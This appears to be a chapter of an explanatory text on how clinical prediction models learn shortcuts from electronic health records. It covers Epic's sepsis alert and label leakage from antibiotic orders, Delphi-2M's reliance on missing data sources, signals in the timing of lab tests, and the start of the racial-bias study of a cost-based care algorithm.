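Electronic patient records are meant to include doctors' decisions, unlike X-rays, which identify the hospital only by accident, through its machines and markers. A model that uses these records can therefore pick up the doctors' suspicions as well as the patient's symptoms. The best-studied example is an alert for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs.

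Sepsis accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. Early antibiotics and fluids improve a patient's chances, but the first signs are vague and no single test confirms the diagnosis. Hospitals therefore want an automatic warning based on data they already collect. Epic Systems built one into its medical record software, which serves 54% of American patients.

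*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) describes the first version as a penalised logistic regression that Epic developed on data from three health systems. Like the pneumonia project's logistic regression, it computes risk from weighted features. The penalty discourages large weights during training, so features that add little end up with weights near zero. The inputs were demographics, chronic illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medications, including antibiotics. The output is a whole number from 0 to 100, the estimated percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis. Many hospitals recalculated it every 15 or 20 minutes and alerted staff when it reached a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

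### How an order reveals a suspicion

Suppose a patient on a ward becomes feverish and confused, and at one o'clock a doctor suspects sepsis. She orders antibiotics, a blood culture to look for bacteria, and a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. The orders enter the record at once. When the model next updates, 15 minutes later, its antibiotic feature changes from 0 to 1.

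Epic has not published the weights, so this example uses an invented weight of 1.5 for antibiotics and a patient whose other features give a risk of 2%. Adding 1.5 to the log odds multiplies the odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5, which raises the risk to 8%. The score rises from 2 to 8, passing the threshold of 6, although the patient's temperature, blood pressure and blood tests have not changed. An order for a blood culture could have a similar effect if it is also an input.

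At two o'clock a laboratory result shows that the kidneys are failing, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A study that counts every score before two o'clock will record a correct warning 45 minutes before the onset of sepsis, even though the doctor had started treatment before the warning appeared.

Training gives antibiotics a positive weight because doctors order them when they suspect an infection, and the doctors are often right. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this label leakage. As with the chest drain, the disease makes a doctor suspicious, and the doctor then orders treatment. But the drain stopped working as a signal when the model moved to a department that takes X-rays before treatment, whereas the antibiotic order fails as a signal in every hospital during the hours before anyone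 suspects sepsis. Testing at a second hospital may not expose the problem, because doctors there also order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the test has to account for when each prediction was made.

### The 2021 validation and Epic's reply

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the scores that Epic's sepsis model gave 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Over 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, the model had an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a score threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the septic patients (67%).

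The model flagged the remaining 843 septic patients, about one for every eight hospitalisations with an alert. All but 183 of them received antibiotics in time under ordinary care, so roughly one alerted hospitalisation in 38 involved a septic patient whom the doctors had been slow to treat.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures to the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The label therefore marked when doctors recognised sepsis, and Singh says "we know that clinicians miss sepsis". He thought Epic's definition of sepsis was a poor one for clinical use, but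 he didn't think the company had made an error in its analysis.

An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the model was meant to find patients who are harder to recognise, that it had identified some up to four hours before clinicians did, and that in live use it would probably have found the 183 who "might have been missed". The spokesperson also objected that the researchers had chosen a threshold that flags many patients and had ignored the fine-tuning that hospitals must do before using the model. According to MedCity News (2021), Epic also said that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and it cited the study by Bennett and colleagues in support of the model.

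The 183 patients are a fair point, since an alert that catches a few neglected cases may be worth having even if its AUROC is poor. The cited study is weaker support. Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked at Epic, found that the model beat the warning score then in use at five Colorado hospitals, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.62. But they too identified sepsis from billing codes, and in their data the model reached its threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test. The model didn't run in the emergency departments, which may explain part of that delay, but doctors would usually have learned nothing new from the alert.

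### Counting only the predictions that came first

Kamran and colleagues tested this concern about timing on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each hospitalisation, they chose a cut-off time, discarded all later scores and kept the highest remaining one. They then calculated the AUROC from these highest scores and repeated the process with other cut-offs.

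| Scores counted | AUROC | Septic patients flagged | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 | | 8% |
| Before the first order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 | | |
| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 | | 6% |
| Before the first of any of these orders or a lactate test | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

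According to Michigan's summary of the 2021 study, the study had already excluded scores recorded after a clinician intervened. But Kamran and colleagues describe its cut-off as the onset of sepsis, and its result of 0.63 is close to their 0.62, which supports their description. The results in the last four rows of the table were therefore new. Before doctors had ordered anything that pointed to sepsis, the model ranked septic patients no better than chance.

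This final cut-off affects most cases, because in 85% of the septic hospitalisations such an order came before the patient met the criteria. American hospitals also have a reason to act early, since the government judges them on how quickly they treat sepsis.

The fall to 0.47 doesn't by itself show that the model was relying on orders, because an earlier cut-off also removes blood results and vital signs and leaves less time for a patient to deteriorate. The records of septic patients held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the time of the first telltale order, compared with 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues therefore trained a simple comparison model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Moving to the earlier cut-off lowered its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.51 and that of Epic's model from 0.62 to 0.47.

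A model without access to orders thus lost 0.09, and Epic's lost 0.15. Much of Epic's drop probably reflects how hard it is to predict sepsis so early. The extra 0.06 is better evidence of a shortcut than the full 0.15, but it is only a rough estimate because the two models differed in other ways. The drop from 0.87 to 0.62 is even harder to interpret, because once patients meet the criteria, their records contain both more treatment and more signs of severe illness. Whatever the causes, the model was accurate at Michigan only when doctors no longer needed it.

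Another hospital system had a similar problem with timing. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston, where the model's first version was running in 2023. In half of the 2,253 visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came only after the sepsis had begun.

### What the second version repaired

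In 2022, Epic released a new version that replaced logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, citing company documents, that Epic reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, changed its definition of sepsis onset and began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. The new definition was Sepsis-3, an international standard that an Epic spokesperson, quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, called the best for the new model.

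Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, in four health systems. They repeated the test the first version had failed, but moved the cut-off to the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
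|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Share of alerts that were right, at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis cases left out by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |

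The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers excluded the model's scores from after clinicians first acted. It would have fallen further if the model had depended mainly on clinicians' orders. Among the septic patients the model flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted.

But part of the rise from 0.47 to 0.80 and above comes from the choice of patients. Kamran and colleagues studied people admitted to hospital, while the new study also included emergency patients who soon went home, and who are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. In the fairest comparison, which uses the same patients for both versions, the first version had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 before the sepsis criteria were met. At its weakest site, it therefore did only slightly better than the 0.62 that Kamran and colleagues found. The second version did better than the first at every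 site and every threshold, and it also did better when the researchers counted only scores from before the clinicians acted.

A separate study at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in New England, shows how much the mix of patients affects the AUROC. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of the model without showing its scores to staff. The AUROC was 0.89 over all 198,494 encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of these involved sepsis, compared with 10% of those that ended in admission. Many of the pairs used to calculate the 0.89 therefore compare a septic inpatient with someone who went home the same day. Pooling hospitals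 inflated the AUROC in a similar way in Zech and colleagues' X-ray study, although here the easy pairs reflect a real difference in how ill the patients were.

Wong, Currey and colleagues also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no complete blood count yet. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if there is no blood count, because they are unreliable, so these patients had no usable score. If they count as missed cases, a threshold that detects 60% of the remaining septic patients detects about 42% of all septic patients at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Earlier alerts might not have helped these patients much, as they were already septic within an hour of arrival, but a hospital that relies on the alert needs another way to find them.

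The labels also depend on the doctors. Under Sepsis-3, as the study applied it, a patient counts as septic only with signs of organ failure, a culture order and at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone overlooked is therefore labelled non-septic, and a patient whose organs fail for another reason may be labelled septic because a doctor suspected an infection. Removing late scores can't correct either error, so the 0.80 to 0.90 measures how well the model anticipates sepsis that doctors later recognise and treat, not how many overlooked cases it would find.

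The alerts were live during the study, which may have created another circularity. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient count as a confirmed case. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates didn't change after the new version arrived and the old version had already been raising alerts. The good overall result at Mass General Brigham, where staff never saw the scores, supports their view.

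Dutta and colleagues also excluded predictions made after clinicians had acted. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC didn't fall when they kept only predictions from before orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only those from before the first lactate order. Yet their discussion reports no significant drop before clinical recognition. The fall might mean that the model still relies on a shortcut, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which usually happens when sepsis is more common in the test group. The restriction may therefore have selected a sicker group, in which patients are harder to rank, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses lactate orders.

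This evidence suggests that the repair removed most of the first version's dependence on orders for cultures and antibiotics. The model may still rely on clinicians' decisions as well as the patient's condition, because its inputs include medications and procedures, and a laboratory result exists only if someone ordered the test. Delphi-2M, a model of lifelong disease risk, raises this wider issue.

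The four-site study also cannot show how much of the improvement came from local training, because all four health systems had fine-tuned the model on their own past patients. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how the model performs at a hospital that installs it as delivered. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

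### Three definitions and two ways of scoring

The same model can look better or worse depending on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues trained the model locally on Sepsis-3, then compared its scores against three definitions of sepsis, each with its own starting time.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Alerts that were right, at the study's chosen thresholds |
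|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public-health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, but it counts fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3, so more of the alerts are false by its criteria than by those of Sepsis-3. Comparing studies by their headline results is therefore risky. The first version's AUROCs of 0.73 in Colorado and 0.63 at Michigan came from different hospitals and used different definitions of sepsis, and it is impossible to tell from those figures alone how much each difference contributed to the gap.

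Whether a study counts patients or individual scores makes a larger difference. A patient in hospital for a week receives hundreds of scores, and most studies use only the highest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), compared this method with one that judges each score as it arrives. The study used 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine in Boston and the second version of the Epic model, without local training.

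The researchers first gave each patient a single score, which was the highest from the eight hours before onset for septic patients and the highest from the whole stay for everyone else. With this method, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and 6 false alerts for every true one. They then evaluated the model every hour, starting two hours after admission, by taking each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checking whether sepsis began within the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

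Scoring by patient makes the model look better than it is in several ways, according to Tuttle and colleagues. The scores counted for a septic patient depend on when the sepsis began, which no doctor knows at the time. Alerts that came before the eight-hour window are ignored. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had little time to set off a false alarm.

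The hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but 0.62 shouldn't replace 0.86 as the model's true accuracy. The hourly figure depends on the chosen windows, and the test is harder because it compares only the patients still in hospital at each hour. Other studies that judged individual predictions got much better results with locally trained versions. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 within four. The lack of local training at Tufts and the method of averaging over hours may each explain part of the difference.

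### False alarms and differences between hospitals

Most of the second version's alerts are false, and a shortcut isn't needed to explain this. The share of alerts that are right, the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on the prevalence π as well as on the model:

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)].

At Michigan, 4.1% of encounters involved sepsis, and at 60% sensitivity the specificity was 0.83. The formula gives 0.0246 / (0.0246 + 0.163), or 13%, which matches the study's result. If the specificity had been 0.96, as at MetroHealth, the PPV would have been 39%, and three alerts in five would still have been false. Kamran and colleagues cite a PPV of 60% as a reasonable target for useful alerts. Reaching it at Michigan would take a specificity of about 0.98.

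These false alarms can harm patients. Staff who see many of them may start to ignore the alert, and those who act on them may give antibiotics to people who don't need them or spend time away from people who are septic. Wong, Currey and colleagues estimate that a hospital would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduced the number of alerts but didn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

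Silencing alerts can also hide ones that are needed. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, without changing the model's calculations, the hourly AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suspect that patients who later became septic often set off an alert too early, which suppressed the later one.

The number of patients that staff can attend to is another limit, and *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) argues that alert thresholds should depend on it. The paper uses data from 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, which were considering the Epic score as a trigger for alerts, to show that a model with a higher AUROC can produce a less effective warning system.

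The timing of sepsis could explain the variation between hospitals, again without a shortcut. The second version did best at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and worst at Michigan, where most of it began later in the stay. Wong, Currey and colleagues point out that sepsis acquired in hospital is more complex and harder to predict. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the first version's performance also varied. The immediate danger for a hospital is using a threshold set elsewhere. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while a threshold of 37 caught the same share at Emory, so Michigan would miss many more patients if it used Emory's setting.

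Evidence that the alert improves care, as distinct from predicting sepsis accurately, is mixed. In a study of more than 200 emergency patients reported by The Hospitalist, the first version made little difference to how soon septic patients received antibiotics. MetroHealth describes a more encouraging trial that randomized whether staff saw an emergency patient's alert. When they did, the alert went to both the doctor and a pharmacist, and those patients received antibiotics significantly faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital. An alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion could therefore still help if it prompts a pharmacist to get the drug to the patient sooner. The four-site study of the second version did not measure the alert's effect on deaths.

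## Delphi-2M and the traces of how records are collected

Epic's first sepsis model picked up doctors' suspicions through the antibiotics they ordered. A patient's record also depends on things doctors don't decide, such as which databases a research project can obtain. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents Delphi-2M, a model that predicts a person's future diseases from past ones. The paper reports that the model, trained on a study of about 500,000 British volunteers called UK Biobank, had learned from gaps in the study's data as well as from illness.

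### From past diagnoses to future rates

Delphi-2M predicts a person's next diagnosis and when it will come. It is a transformer, a network that processes a sequence and learns how much each earlier item should count in a prediction, the same design the language model GPT-2 uses to predict the next fragment of text. With 2.2 million adjustable weights, Delphi-2M is tiny compared with language models. It learned from the histories of 402,799 participants.

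The input for one person is a list of events, each with an age. A woman's list might contain her sex at birth, asthma at 12, a high body mass index at 50 and gallstones at 54. Each disease appears once, at the age of its first record, under one of 1,256 codes from the International Classification of Diseases. The model uses sex, body mass, smoking and alcohol as inputs but doesn't predict them. The researchers also inserted "no event" entries at random ages, one every five years on average, because healthy people can go decades without a diagnosis while their risks change with age.

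The model turns each entry into 120 numbers, combines them with a code for the person's age, and passes them through 12 layers in which later entries draw information from earlier ones. The result is a number z for death and for each disease, which gives a daily rate λ = e^z. The probability of the disease within a year is then

P = 1 − exp(−365.25 × λ).

If z is −12, for example, the rate is about 6 in a million per day and the yearly risk is 0.22%. The probability that a given disease comes next is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Training penalises the model for giving a low probability to the diagnosis that came next, and for predicting the waiting time badly. To simulate a future, the researchers draw the next disease and its date from these rates, add them to the list and repeat.

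Among participants held out of training, the AUROC for the next diagnosis averaged about 0.76 within groups of the same age and sex. It fell to 0.70 for predictions made ten years ahead. Shmatko and colleagues point out that a next diagnosis often follows within weeks of the last, as an illness develops or doctors refine their findings, so the lower figure is more relevant to prevention. The model predicted heart disease and dementia about as well as standard clinical scores, but it predicted diabetes less well than a single blood marker, HbA1c.

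### How one diagnosis reveals a data source

UK Biobank collects diagnoses from general practitioners, hospitals, cancer and death registries, and the participants' own reports. Some of these sources are unavailable for some people or periods. Any diagnoses that only a missing source would have provided are then absent from the person's record, which makes them look healthier than they are.

Suppose a study has 10,000 participants and holds hospital records for 6,000 of them (the numbers are invented). Everyone has the same 2% risk of developing septicaemia, a severe bloodstream infection, over the next ten years, and cases appear only in hospital records. Of the 6,000 people with hospital records, 5,400 already have a hospital diagnosis unrelated to septicaemia, such as a hernia.

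| | Earlier hospital diagnosis | No earlier hospital diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records held | 5,400 | 600 |
| Hospital records missing | 0 | 4,000 |
| People who get septicaemia | 108 | 92 |
| Septicaemia cases on record | 108 | 12 |
| Recorded risk | 2.0% | 0.26% |

A hernia now seems to raise the risk of septicaemia nearly eightfold, but only because people with a recorded hernia are those whose septicaemia would also be recorded. A model that predicts 2% for people with a hospital diagnosis and 0.26% for everyone else is perfectly calibrated against the records. Its AUROC is 0.68 for recorded septicaemia but would be 0.50 for all 200 real cases. Testing on held-out participants would not expose the error, for the same reason as with the chest drains.

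Delphi-2M predicted diseases found only in hospital records at about ten times the rate, on average, for people whose history included another hospital record as for people without one. Hospitals supplied 93% of the septicaemia diagnoses, and the model predicted septicaemia at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital data.

Shmatko and colleagues found the pattern by sorting diseases by the source of their records. For each disease, they calculated the share of records that came from hospitals, then compared the predicted rate after a person's first hospital diagnosis with the rate without one. They repeated the comparison for general practice. They also used Shapley additive explanations (SHAP) to measure how each diagnosis in a person's history affected the predictions.

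A SHAP value is an input's average effect on a model's output when a program adds it to different combinations of the other inputs. Suppose the model's output z, the logarithm of a disease's predicted rate, is −10 for an empty history, −9 with diagnosis A alone, −9.5 with B alone and −8 with both. Adding A raises z by 1 if B is absent and by 1.5 if B is present, so A's SHAP value is the average, 1.25. B's is 0.75, and together they account for the whole rise of 2. A's value of 1.25 corresponds to multiplying the rate by e^1.25, or about 3.5. For Delphi-2M, the program replaced diagnoses with "no event" entries and recorded how z changed. In one person's history, it attributed a 19-fold increase in the predicted risk of pancreatic cancer to a series of digestive diseases.

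The researchers then arranged the SHAP values of all diseases by dominant source, meaning one that supplied more than 65% of a disease's records. Diseases had more influence on others from the same source. Some of the clusters in the model's representation of diseases also matched the sources.

These measurements can't separate the artefact from real illness. People who have been in hospital are sicker on average, and hospital diseases such as heart attacks and septicaemia are severe, so a true link between a hospital history and these diseases is likely. SHAP has the same limit, since it measures how much the model uses a diagnosis, whatever the reason for the association. Shmatko and colleagues conclude only that some of the links are artefacts, and accept that others may reflect genuine clusters of disease or routes to diagnosis. The tenfold difference is therefore best read as an upper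 limit on the average effect of missing sources on these diseases.

### Recruiting only the living

UK Biobank recruited most of its participants between the ages of 40 and 70. They had to be alive to join, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment, although they include diagnoses going back to childhood. A person who developed an aggressive cancer at 45 could join at 55 only if they had survived it. The data therefore understate both mortality at these ages and the frequency of diseases that kill quickly.

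This bias can also produce a spurious signal, though it doesn't come from missing sources. The study recorded smoking, alcohol and body mass at recruitment, and deaths could appear in the data only from then on. A model could learn that any such entry, even "never smoked", precedes a jump in mortality. To break the link, Shmatko and colleagues moved these entries by a random amount, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They admit that this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking, alcohol and weight in the model. Moving the entries also can't add back the people who died before they could volunteer.

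### What the Danish test can show

Shmatko and colleagues tested the model, without retraining, on 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80. The model received their diagnoses up to the start of 2016 and predicted new diagnoses in 2017. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test in UK Biobank, and diseases that were easy to predict in one country tended to be easy to predict in the other (a correlation of 0.76). Tom Fitzgerald, one of the researchers, called the drop in performance a "very marginal loss" in an interview with Diagnostics World News (2025).

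The Danish data came from a national hospital register and a register of deaths. Every Dane's hospital diagnoses were available in principle, so having one was not a sign that a person's record included a source missing for others. If Delphi-2M's rankings had come mainly from missing sources, it should have done much worse on these data. Its performance there is good evidence that it learned many real patterns of disease.

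It is weaker evidence about the size of the artefact. The Danish histories averaged about six diagnoses per person, so most people probably had at least one hospital diagnosis, and a signal that nearly everyone shares has little effect on a ranking. The predictions would be wrong for people with no hospital history. In the invented example, such a person would get a risk of 0.26% instead of 2%, and an AUROC averaged over the population could hide this. People who have never been in hospital also really are healthier, so a rule learned from missing records could rank Danes fairly well for a legitimate reason.

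The difference of 0.02 could also have other causes. The Danish data lacked information on smoking, alcohol and body mass, which probably lowered the score, but the Danish records were more uniform, which may have raised it. The British score is also an uncertain basis for comparison, because it was measured on records with the same gaps as the training data, and most of the people in that test had earlier data in the training set.

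### Successors in 2026

*DT-Transformer* (Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor, trained a model of almost the same design and size on data from a working health system instead of a research study, using the records of 1.7 million Mass General Brigham patients. The model's median AUROC for the next diagnosis was 0.871, but that diagnosis typically came only 42 days later. When the model used records up to the end of 2022 to predict new diagnoses in 2024, the median was 0.713. Its AUROC for death in that test was 0.693, below the 0.716 of a baseline that used only age and sex.

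This system's records leave out care that patients receive elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these gaps may explain why their predictions lost accuracy faster with time than Delphi-2M's did. They also added repeated diagnoses to the input, hoping the model would learn more about each illness, but the AUROC fell by 0.014 to 0.020 for predictions up to a year ahead. Most of the repeats came close together and probably reflected repeated paperwork within one episode of care.

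Other groups are building on such models. *Marrying Generative Model of Healthcare Events with Digital Twin of Social Determinants* (2026) trains Delphi on 448,651 people as the main comparison for a new method. *From Trajectories to Phenotypes* (2026) uses the representations of a UK Biobank disease-history model to help train another model on measurements from medical images, which raised the mean AUROC from 0.607 to 0.636. This kind of reuse could pass on artefacts along with useful patterns, and so could training on synthetic data. When Shmatko and colleagues trained a new model only on histories generated by Delphi-2M, it scored 0.74 on real participants, so the synthetic histories kept most of what the original model had learned.

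HealthFormer, described in *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026), avoids part of the problem by learning mainly from measurements instead of diagnosis codes. In ordinary care, the fact that a measurement was taken can reveal a great deal about a person's health, but it reveals little when a study measures everyone on the same schedule. HealthFormer used 667 kinds of measurement from over 15,000 closely studied volunteers, and it improved prediction for 27 of 30 outcomes in four other cohorts.

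### When a doctor orders a test

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the 272 kinds of laboratory test they examined (86%), having had the test was associated with whether a patient was alive three years later, whatever the result. Patients who had been tested were usually less likely to survive, but for 22 tests they were more likely to. Those 22 included cholesterol tests, which doctors order at routine check-ups.

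The researchers then compared how well each test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test of the same kind) predicted survival. They built simple models that combined either the result or the timing with age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 118 (68%) of the 174 tests that improved on age, sex and race alone.

The white blood cell count, which rises in many infections, is their main example.

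| White cell count | Result | Alive after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Taken at 4 am | normal | 85.4% |
| Taken at 4 pm | abnormally low | 93.0% |
| Taken at 4 pm | abnormally high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the last | normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the last | abnormally high | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order this test in the middle of the night unless they think a patient is ill. The setting explains part of the difference, since night-time tests mostly come from people already in hospital, but the hour still predicted survival after the researchers allowed for this. Daily variation in some blood values may also contribute. The models were deliberately simple, so the study doesn't show that timing would predict survival better than test results in a model that also included the patient's diseases and medications.

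The absence of a test is informative too. In *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019) used only which of 36 laboratory tests were missing as inputs to a logistic regression. It predicted death within 30 days of leaving intensive care with an AUROC of 0.68. Discarding patients with incomplete records doesn't avoid the problem, because it leaves a sicker group. In *Hidden in plain sight* by Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), surgical patients with severe, life-threatening illness had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy ones.

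### Equal scores and unequal reliance on timing

A signal's presence in the records doesn't determine how much a trained model will use it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but differ in what they have learned. One of the paper's experiments used data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs and a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within the next 48 hours.

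Doctors diagnose this injury from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning as part of a broad set of tests. Patients who need closer monitoring also have it measured at other times, often with fewer other tests. The time of a measurement and the tests done with it therefore indicate how worried the staff are.

The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, using three network designs with five random seeds each. A seed determines the random numbers used in training, such as the starting weights. All 15 versions scored similarly on the ordinary test set, between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point measure that is higher when a model finds more cases with fewer false alarms. The researchers then shifted every patient's data to a different time of day without changing any test result. In a second trial, they also removed all blood tests outside a basic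 set of seven.

Both changes lowered performance and made the versions differ more from one another, and the effects were largest when the researchers combined them. Two versions that differed only in their seed reacted very differently. Risk estimates changed far more in one than in the other, and most of the decisions that flipped were for different patients or different times in the two versions. Removing blood tests also removes medical information, so the resulting fall in performance doesn't prove that the model relied on a shortcut. Shifting the clock is a cleaner test, although D'Amour and colleagues note that kidney function varies somewhat over the day.

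They also trained a version with no time information, and it did just as well on the ordinary test set, so the time of day was a shortcut the model did not need. Delphi-2M's missing sources are a harder case because they affect the labels as well as the inputs. In the invented study, a model that did not use the source would score 0.50 instead of 0.68 on the recorded cases, while its score on the real cases would not change. Choosing the model with the best test score would therefore select one that relies on the artefact.

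Shmatko and colleagues retrained Delphi-2M on four different splits of the data to confirm that their method was reproducible. Models with similar accuracy across the splits could still differ in how much their predictions depend on which sources are missing. A test like D'Amour and colleagues' could measure this dependence directly by deleting one source from people's complete records and comparing each model's predictions before and after.

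### Whether a stable trace is a fair predictor

Agniel and colleagues object to treating such traces as noise. A doctor's decision to order a test at 4 am reflects experience and an examination of the patient that the record often doesn't capture in any other way. They suggest that insurers could use this information to forecast costs, and researchers to estimate how ill patients were. Sharafoddini and colleagues' results support this view, since adding information about which tests were missing to a standard severity score for intensive care improved its predictions of death.

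Like the insurer's forecast of pneumonia deaths, this works only while doctors keep their habits. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built on such habits might work only at the two hospitals they studied, and would need updating as the habits change. A new laboratory machine or a different night shift could alter the timing of tests. Like the first sepsis alert, such a model would also add little to what the doctor who ordered the test already suspected.

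Missing data sources can make a prediction wrong even if nothing ever changes. In the invented study, 0.26% is the correct forecast of how often septicaemia will appear in the records of people without a hospital diagnosis, as long as the gaps remain, but their risk of actually getting septicaemia is 2%. The error wouldn't cancel out if predictions were added up for a whole population, as Shmatko and colleagues propose for health planning. The predicted total would be 120 cases when 200 people fall ill.

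So even when the process behind a signal is stable, the recorded outcome must be the one that matters, or the researchers must model the difference. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) tries to model it for chronic kidney disease in UK Biobank. The study excludes participants without general-practice records, which avoids the problem of that missing source but leaves a smaller and perhaps less typical group. It then estimates the risk of disease separately from the chance that testing reveals it. The model lets age, diabetes and deprivation affect both, but lets smoking and body mass affect only the risk. That last assumption may be wrong, because doctors may well be quicker to test patients who smoke or are overweight.

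## Health-care cost used as a measure of illness

Gaps in UK Biobank's sources gave some people the wrong label, but even a complete and accurate label can measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

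The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments with their regular doctor. Places are expensive, so a health system wants to fill them with the patients who would benefit most. Nobody can observe that benefit in advance, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The developer of this algorithm used future medical spending as its measure of need.

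### What the algorithm predicted

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, with the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Race was not an input. The academic hospital in the study automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients who scored above the 55th percentile, it asked their doctors to consider enrolment.

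Obermeyer and colleagues studied 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary-care patients between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label as well as the patients' later health records, a combination that outsiders rarely get for a commercial product. They could therefore check the same scores against both cost and illness. For an outcome Y and a score R, they counted the algorithm as unbiased if

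E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white],

meaning that Black and white patients with the same score have the same average outcome.

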